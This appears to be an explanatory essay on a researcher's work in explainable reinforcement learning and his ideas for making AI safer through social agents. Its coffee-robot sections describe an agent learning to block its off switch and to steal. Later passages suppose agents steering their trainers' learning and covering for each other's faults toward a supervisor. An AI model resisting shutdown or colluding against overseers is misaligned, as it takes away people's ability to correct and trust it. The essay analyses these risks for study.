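The paper describes how each of three existing XRL methods could explain a behavior measure. The first, from *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) by Yuzheng Hu and colleagues, is the closest to Experience Breakdown. It scores every record in the training data. A record is one moment at which the agent observed something, acted and received a reward.

The score compares the gradient of the behavior measure *m* with the gradient of *L*<sub>i</sub>, record *i*'s contribution to the objective that PPO, the training algorithm, is designed to increase. A gradient lists how fast a quantity rises as each of the network's parameters increases, so it points in the direction that raises the quantity fastest. The score is the inner product of the two gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

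*I*<sub>i</sub> = ∇*m* · ∇*L*<sub>i</sub>

If the score is positive, learning from that record pushed the behavior up, and if it is negative, learning from the record pushed it down. (Programmers often write PPO's objective as a loss to be reduced, which reverses the signs.)

A toy agent with two parameters illustrates this. Parameter *c* controls how likely the agent is to cooperate after its opponent cooperated, and *d* controls how likely it is to cooperate after its opponent defected. The logistic function 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns each parameter into a probability. Both parameters start at 0, which gives probabilities of one half. At that point, each probability rises a quarter as fast as its parameter. The reciprocity measure averages over the two situations, which halves that rate, so its gradient is (1/8, −1/8), meaning that reciprocity goes up if *c* rises or *d* falls.

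A record's PPO gradient, at the start of an update, is the *advantage* times the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. The advantage is how much better things turned out than the agent's estimate. Take two records:

| What happened | Advantage | PPO gradient (*c*, *d*) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent had defected, agent cooperated | −2 | (0, −1) | +1/8 |
| Opponent had cooperated, agent defected | +1 | (−1/2, 0) | −1/16 |

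In the first record, the agent cooperated with a defector and did badly, so it learned to cooperate less with defectors, which makes it more reciprocal. In the second, it exploited a cooperator and did well, so it became less reciprocal. If most of the records with large scores in a real run were like the second, Rachum would have an answer to his original question: exploiting cooperators is too rewarding.

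Interpreting the scores is harder than it looks, as Rachum found with a simpler puzzle that he set his subscribers. An agent walks along a corridor toward an exit in cell 7. It is blind, so it has the same estimate of how well things will go wherever it stands. Rachum asked which moment in training did most to teach it to go left, away from the exit. The answer is going left from cell 6, next to the exit. The algorithm credits that move because it lands the agent in cell 5, which is still only two steps from the exit and so much better than the agent's estimate. Going right from cell 6 gets even more credit, so cell 6 as a whole teaches the agent to go right. Rachum concluded that he had been asking the wrong question. A list of the highest-scoring records can therefore mislead anyone who does not also add up the records that pushed the agent the other way.

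A second weakness is that the scores cover only one round of training at a time, so they miss a record whose main effect was to lead the agent into new situations, where it later learned the behavior. The theory behind the scores also assumes plain gradient descent, while PPO programs usually use the more elaborate Adam method.

One of the other two adaptations, based on a method called SVERL-P, would divide the credit for a behavior among the features the agent observes, such as its distance from the car ahead. The other, based on COUNTERPOL, would look for the smallest change to the policy that brings the behavior to a chosen level.

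### Had anyone done it before?

In February 2026, Rachum told his subscribers that nobody had developed his technique and that "no one even expressed the problem in the way that I did". The first claim does not fit well with the paper he finished a month later. Hu and colleagues could already find the training records that most influenced an agent's tendency to take a given action in a given state. Their method can be adapted to explain a behavior by replacing the probability of that action with a measure of the behavior and leaving the rest of the formula unchanged. The paper says this, and calls the older target "close to describing behavior". By Rachum's description, Experience Breakdown does the same job as this modified method. He may well have invented it independently, but it differed little from published work.

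The second half is better supported. None of the methods the paper surveys lets a user name a pattern of behavior and ask for its cause. But Rishav, Nath and colleagues had already objected, in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that existing methods overlook the recurring strategies that drive agents. Their own method finds such patterns automatically and uses them to explain single actions, so the user cannot choose a pattern and ask where it came from. Amitai had also come close. His earlier tool ASQ-IT lets a user describe a driving situation and plays back recorded clips that match it. He and his co-authors had called for a language that could express more abstract questions about behavior, and BXRL is a reasonable answer.

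### Learning to drive, and to crash

Rachum wanted to give other researchers something to try these ideas on, so he rewrote HighwayEnv, a popular driving simulation, in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing. In the new version, HighJax, the agent drives on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead of it. At each step it can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It receives up to 0.4 points for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right. If it crashes, it loses 1 point and the episode ends.

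The paper follows one agent through training. In the first million steps it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. Over the next three million it kept right more consistently, and survival reached 0.85. Then it began to speed up and crashed more often. Rachum and colleagues' explanation is that the agent gained more reward from the extra speed than it lost from the additional crashes. Driving at full speed brings 0.4 points more per step than driving at the lowest speed, so two and a half steps make up for the crash penalty, though not for the reward the agent misses because the episode ends early.

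They then defined a measure of crashing behavior. They hand-picked six scenes in which the car crashed two steps after the agent moved left (two scenes), moved right (two) or sped up (two). The measure is the average probability that a policy makes the fatal move in these scenes, and the paper plots it over training.

This shows that the measure can be computed and tracked, which is all the paper claims for it. Six scenes cover only a few of the ways to crash, so a policy that had learned to avoid these crashes could still be dangerous elsewhere. The plot doesn't explain anything either. The explanation in terms of speed came from looking at the rewards, before the measure was introduced.

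The software is probably more useful than the demonstration. Its package page, *HighJax*, describes a companion program called Octane, in which a researcher watches a recorded drive, stops at an interesting moment and marks which actions she does or does not want there. The training program then scores every new version of the agent on that behavior. One reason the paper gives for the rewrite is that nobody can compute gradients through the original simulation, but the paper's own measures do not need those gradients because they depend only on the agent's network. For these measures, the main benefits of HighJax are speed and Octane. Rachum released the code for anyone to use.

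### A problem without a solution

Rachum had planned to give half the paper to the problem and half to his solution, Experience Breakdown. He left the solution out because, in his words, it "didn't work" this time. He suspects it worked the summer before because his agents then had fewer and simpler things to observe. If he is right, the method is seriously limited, because the agents people most want explained observe far more than a car and its four nearest neighbors.

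The paper therefore implements no explanation method, neither his own nor any of the three adaptations. It also does not test whether explanations of behavior help people understand an agent or make better decisions about it. It describes this as an open question and calls for experiments with objective measures of success.

They also acknowledge a difficulty with the definition. Somebody has to choose the observations, and a poor choice gives a misleading number. If a researcher measures overtaking by the chance of changing lanes 20 meters behind another car, a driver who prefers to wait until 10 meters will seem never to overtake. A network may also respond absurdly to situations it never gets into, and including those situations would distort the measure. Overtaking also involves moving out, speeding up and moving back, and a good measure would have to combine these actions. They cite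 research that might help with each of these problems, but try none of it. The problem looks worse for language models. The paper's sample measure of sycophancy is the probability of the sentence "You're right to push back", but a model can flatter in countless other ways.

Rachum thought the paper was well written and well argued, but not as good as he had wanted, because it was "only a problem formulation without a solution". He and his co-authors submitted it in March 2026 to the Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC), planned for that August in Montreal. He then considered either trying to repair Experience Breakdown or working on an idea for comparing XRL methods. Such comparisons are hard while the field has no agreed definition of an explanation, let alone a good one.

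By the end of April he had settled on the comparison project, but he had not given details of how it would work or told his subscribers of any decision from RLC. His second internship at CHAI was due to begin in May, and the center's workshop had accepted a poster on BXRL. Despite the change of subject, in May 2026 Rachum still described his strategy on his website as taking lessons from animal and human societies and applying them to AI agents, and his list of papers there ended with the one on dominance hierarchies.

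## How does he think AI can be made safe, and how well is that supported?

Rachum thinks AI agents could become safer by learning to live with one another, as people do. He has held this view since 2022, but his reasons have changed. At first he hoped that agents that repay kindness would show how moral values can arise. By 2024 he was arguing that people would find groups of agents easier to understand and correct. In 2025 he and David Manheim suggested that agents might learn empathy through conflict.

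### The coffee robot

In 2022, Rachum asked on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often discuss their work, whether anyone had built a working demonstration of a thought experiment by Stuart Russell. In it, a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

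Rachum imagined one agent that could turn on a second agent to make coffee. The second would eventually learn to stop the first from turning it off, although its reward was "completely innocent". For example, the second agent might earn 10 points for a cup of coffee and lose 1 point for blocking the switch. If the first agent turns it off too early one time in five, it averages 8 points by leaving the switch alone and 9 by blocking it, so training favors blocking. Rachum wanted to vary the setup to see what made this behavior more or less likely, and to show a video of it to people outside the field.

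A reader named Charlie pointed Rachum to AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from DeepMind that already included an off switch. Charlie advised against working on such grids, saying they show the problem but are too simple to show a solution. Another reader, Koen, thought they could show solutions well enough, but doubted that a demonstration would persuade anyone who had rejected the thought experiment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Rachum posted the same question, someone recommended an explanatory video with a million views. Rachum looked through software that another reader suggested, but thought a layperson would not understand its charts.

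He dropped the idea when he saw that the DeepMind paper linked to a video that was, he told Koen, "pretty close to what I wanted to do". He thought he could improve on it only slightly. His version would also have shown less than Russell claims. An agent trained by trial and error learns to block the switch only after the switch has stopped it from getting coffee many times, while Russell is concerned about a machine clever enough to foresee the problem the first time.

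### Moral values from selfish rewards

In August 2022 Rachum went to a summer school in Prague on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Some researchers there wanted to reward an AI for moral behavior, while others wanted to limit its actions or shut it down after a bad one. Rachum had a hunch that neither approach would work, and that moral values would have to emerge in agents that pursue a selfish reward. An agent that learned to reciprocate would be a first example. He hoped it would help alignment researchers, who had very little data about the kind of AI that worried them.

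But reciprocity is a weak basis for an AI's morality toward people. It benefits an agent only when the other side can return the favor or the injury and the two are likely to meet again. An AI that no longer needed people, and that they could not punish, would have no selfish reason to reciprocate.

In the broader mission statement on his site, Rachum says he wants to make AI safe by "improving the social behavior of AI agents", using lessons from animal and human societies. He aims to address both the harms of today's language models and the risk that a future AI could threaten humanity's existence. He places his approach within Cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people, and Multipolar AI, which concerns a future with many powerful AI systems instead of a single dominant one. He kept the statement on his site after his research moved on to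 explaining agents.

Agents that treat one another well may still treat people badly, as the members of a price-fixing cartel do. The mission statement does not address this problem. Rachum's profile for the Future of Life Institute, whose community of AI safety researchers he joined in 2024, at least gives a reason why people would benefit.

### Why a group might be easier to understand

In the profile, Rachum connects social behavior to two goals of safety research. One is *interpretability*, or how far people can understand why an AI system does what it does. The other is *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. His argument has four steps:

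1. A team of people works more transparently than one person.
2. Researchers can get agents to develop the social dynamics that people use in teams.
3. These dynamics will make a group of agents transparent in the same way.
4. A group of agents working on a task can therefore be easier to understand and correct than a single agent.

Rachum states the first and last steps, and calls achieving the second his major challenge. He takes the third for granted.

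He does not say why teams are more transparent. One likely reason is that people who work together have to tell each other what they are doing, so an outsider can listen in. In their paper on dominance hierarchies, Rachum and colleagues gave a different reason. People in a group balance their private rivalries against outside pressure to produce good results, and if agents did the same, their human operators might recognize the process as similar to their own.

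Rachum planned to use opponent shaping to get agents to reciprocate and form teams. This approach had already produced tit-for-tat between selfish learners. LOLA, the method that produced it, predicts the partner's next learning step. M-FOS instead treats a long stretch of the partner's training as a single game, and the agent learns by trial and error which behavior steers the partner's learning in its favor.

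Rachum was most excited about M-FOS when he wrote the profile. By May 2024, he had decided that it was a complex solution to a problem he didn't have, and switched to POLA, a refinement of LOLA. His POLA agents learned to reciprocate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but he reported that September that they then went on to extort each other "in an unstable way". He also tried between five and ten environments in the hope that agents would form something like teams, and none worked.

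In game theory, an extortionate player makes sure that it gains more from cooperation than its partner does, by a fixed ratio. With the rewards in Rachum's version of the game, a player can extort by cooperating with these probabilities:

| What happened last round | Chance the extortionist cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortionist defected | 50% |
| Only the partner defected | 30% |
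| Both defected | 0% |

A partner that always cooperates with this player earns an average of 1/7 of a point a round, while the extortionist earns 9/7. Each would get −1 if both always defected, so the partner gains 8/7 and the extortionist gains 16/7, twice as much. The partner still does better by always cooperating than by always defecting, which soon leaves it with −1 a round. But when two such extortionists meet, they eventually both defect in the same round, and neither ever cooperates again. Each then has a reason to change its strategy, which may be why Rachum's agents never settled.

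Opponent shaping also creates a safety problem, because an agent that has learned to steer how other agents learn might use the same skill on the people who train it.

### Can AI agents learn to be good?

The Future of Life Institute also invited Rachum to write for its blog. *Can AI agents learn to be good?* (Rachum, 2024) explained the dangers of AI agents to the general public. He wrote that an agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions without waiting for a person to ask. He treated this difference as a matter of degree. A self-driving car goes where its passenger tells it, like an elevator, but makes thousands of small decisions along the way. As an example of the risks, he cited the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market.

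He then returned to the coffee robot, which in his retelling learns to pay with a stolen credit card and to cut in line. Given the right hardware, it might kill the other customers to save time. Rachum's robot is dangerous because its reward covers only the quality, price and speed of the coffee, so a better reward might fix it. Russell's point about the off switch is different, because a robot with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being turned off.

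Rachum doubted that rules would make AI safe. People had quickly found ways around ChatGPT's rules, and they found new ways each time OpenAI tightened them. He also suspected that every system of moral rules contains a dilemma it cannot resolve without breaking or adding a rule, much as Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. He offered no proof, and his own example, the trolley problem, does not support the comparison. In it, a person must choose between letting five people die and diverting a trolley so that it kills one. The rule "always save the greater number" gives a clear answer, even though many people dislike what that rule demands in other cases.

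His alternative was to let agents learn right and wrong from each other, since people form their ideas of goodness through experiences with other people. He drew on a 2023 paper led by his mentor, Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, which proposed a social path to human-like AI. Rachum acknowledged that nobody was applying this research to AI safety yet. He left open how agents would develop the far more advanced social behavior this would require, including an understanding of right and wrong, and how researchers would then get them to apply that understanding to real tasks in a way that fits human values.

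The post also lists more direct approaches by other researchers. Alan Chan and colleagues, for example, proposed giving agents identifiers, monitoring them in real time and logging their activity. These measures could help people see what agents are doing whether or not the agents are sociable.

### A conservative view of alignment

In 2025 Rachum and Manheim, whose nonprofit ALTER had funded Rachum's research, published three posts on LessWrong: *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, *Messy on Purpose* and *12 Angry Agents*. They described themselves as part of a conservative minority among alignment researchers, meaning that they wanted to keep social rules unless someone shows that the rules do harm.

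In the first post, Rachum and Manheim argued that most plans for alignment try to remove disagreement, and that this would destroy much of what makes life meaningful. They drew on agonistic democracy, a school of political thought which holds that conflict is essential to democracy and that institutions should contain it without ending it. They also compared AI to a child. In their view, parents pass on their values partly by setting limits, which can be painful, and don't succeed by producing copies of themselves. They therefore wanted AI systems that help communities maintain their norms and settle disputes, and that sometimes say no. They also wanted moral failure to cause an AI something like the pain it causes people.

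One of their main targets was Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and had grown up closer together. A commenter objected that this proposal does not require people to agree, because if their wishes conflicted, the AI would help only where they overlapped. One of the authors replied that this was possible in principle, but that supporters expect most disagreements to disappear, and that an AI that settles conflicts for people may take away something they value. Manheim almost certainly wrote the authors' replies, since Rachum's LessWrong profile from that autumn shows no comments by him under the post.

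Other commenters asked how human institutions could survive powerful AI. One argued that anyone who kept to the old rules would lose out economically to those who abandoned them. Manheim answered that he and Rachum had not claimed otherwise. He agreed that the current path would not preserve human values, and said the post was about which future people should want. That scope is reasonable for a first post, but it leaves the practical objection unanswered.

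Another commenter pointed out that people tolerate disagreement partly because they depend on one another, and nobody can rule alone. A sufficiently capable AI would not depend on anyone. This objection also applies to Rachum's wider program, because the lessons he wants to borrow come from societies whose members need each other.

In the second, more practical post, Rachum and Manheim proposed giving AI systems responsibilities, such as following existing norms and avoiding unacceptable harm, instead of a goal to maximize. If a system had to pursue a goal, they preferred a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best one, since the most extreme action is often the most dangerous. They also wanted veto points, limits on the speed of change and permissions that expire, so that people could undo mistakes. These suggestions would be useful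 even to someone who rejects Rachum and Manheim's politics.

Their appeal to Arrow's impossibility theorem is less convincing. They took it to mean that a society must either live with conflict or erase the losing cultures. Arrow proved the narrower result that no voting system based on people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. A society can give up one of those conditions, or consider how strongly people feel, without erasing anyone.

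They also suggested that Rachum's work on dominance hierarchies might help build AI systems that coexist with people, though they called it "several steps removed from solutions". One of those steps, extending the work to agents with unequal abilities, looks very hard. His agents had equal abilities, so any of them could end up on top. People competing with more capable AI systems would be more likely to end up at the bottom, and the lowest-ranked agent in Rachum's game lost points in every round.

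### Pain and empathy

The third post is the closest to an experiment. In *12 Angry Agents*, Rachum and Manheim (2025) used an example from *12 Angry Men*, a 1957 film about a jury deciding whether a boy murdered his father. A witness has heard the boy shout that he would kill his father. During an argument, one juror shouts the same threat at another without meaning it, and the others begin to see the boy's words differently. Rachum and Manheim called this *resonance*. The conflict between the two jurors matches the one between the boy and his father, as well as conflicts inside the other jurors' minds. Rachum and Manheim suggested that empathy works this way and that agents might acquire it through conflicts of their own.

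They thought such agents would need something like pain, and argued that pain's most important property is that it makes living things perform worse. They proposed adding random noise to an agent's network whenever its reward falls below a threshold, with more noise for lower rewards. The noise might fade gradually after the reward recovers. A hurt agent makes worse choices, which may lower its reward further, so a partner that relies on it would learn to protect it from pain.

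A commenter asked why evolution would not have removed such a handicap. Rachum replied that it is "a bug on the individual level but a feature on the social level", and that it would be hard to be friends with someone who had no insecurities. The objection is even stronger for trained agents, because training rewards each agent for its own results and so will push it to perform well despite the noise.

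Even if the noise worked as intended, the partner's care would last only as long as it was useful. Rachum and Manheim acknowledged that an agent competing with another may learn to cause it pain. They called the whole scheme "a wild, wild guess" and admitted they did not know how to get from pain to resonance, from resonance to empathy, or from empathy to real-world tasks.

### Would social agents be easier to correct?

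None of Rachum's published experiments measures whether social agents are easier to understand or correct than solitary ones. The paper on dominance hierarchies presents this only as a hypothesis about agents built on large models that handle both text and images, and the team trained no such agents.

Its results do give some indirect evidence, but it is mixed. A stable hierarchy makes a group easier to describe, because if there are no cycles, an observer can use a single ranking to predict who will yield in every pair. But the hierarchy also resisted change, since two experienced agents were enough to pass most of it on to four newcomers. If someone replaced most of a group to correct a harmful convention, the remaining members could likewise pass it on.

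Cooperation can also make a group less transparent. Suppose two agents check each other's work for a human supervisor. If each reported fault reduces the other agent's reward, then reporting one is like defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and keeping quiet is like cooperating. Agents that reciprocate could learn to cover for each other. Human teams do this too, and their transparency depends on what their members gain or lose by speaking up. This weakens the first step of Rachum's argument.

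Experiments with language models support his concern about selfish agents more than his solution. EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, which summarizes work by a University of Toronto research group, includes a 2026 study by Pepijn Cobben and colleagues. They tested 15 leading models on 2,009 risky scenarios built around games such as Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models reached the best outcome for the group in 62 percent of all scenarios, but in only 44 percent of those based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a 2025 study, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models decide whether to contribute to a shared fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem before answering, sustained cooperation less well than ordinary language models. These models are no longer the latest, but the comparison suggests that better reasoning does not by itself make agents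 cooperative.

Rachum could fairly answer that these models had not been trained together. He expects social ties to form when agents train in the same group for a long time, which the experiments did not test. But the remedies that helped in Cobben and colleagues' study were mediation, contracts and structured communication, which recovered 14 to 18 percent of the lost benefit. People can design and inspect these, whereas Rachum wants social behavior to emerge without being scripted.

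To test his argument directly, researchers could give people a group of agents and a single agent that do the same job equally well, plant the same fault in each, and compare how quickly people find and fix it. They could also use Rachum's later work on behavior measures to score how likely each agent is to report a partner's fault, and see whether the score falls as the agents become more cooperative.
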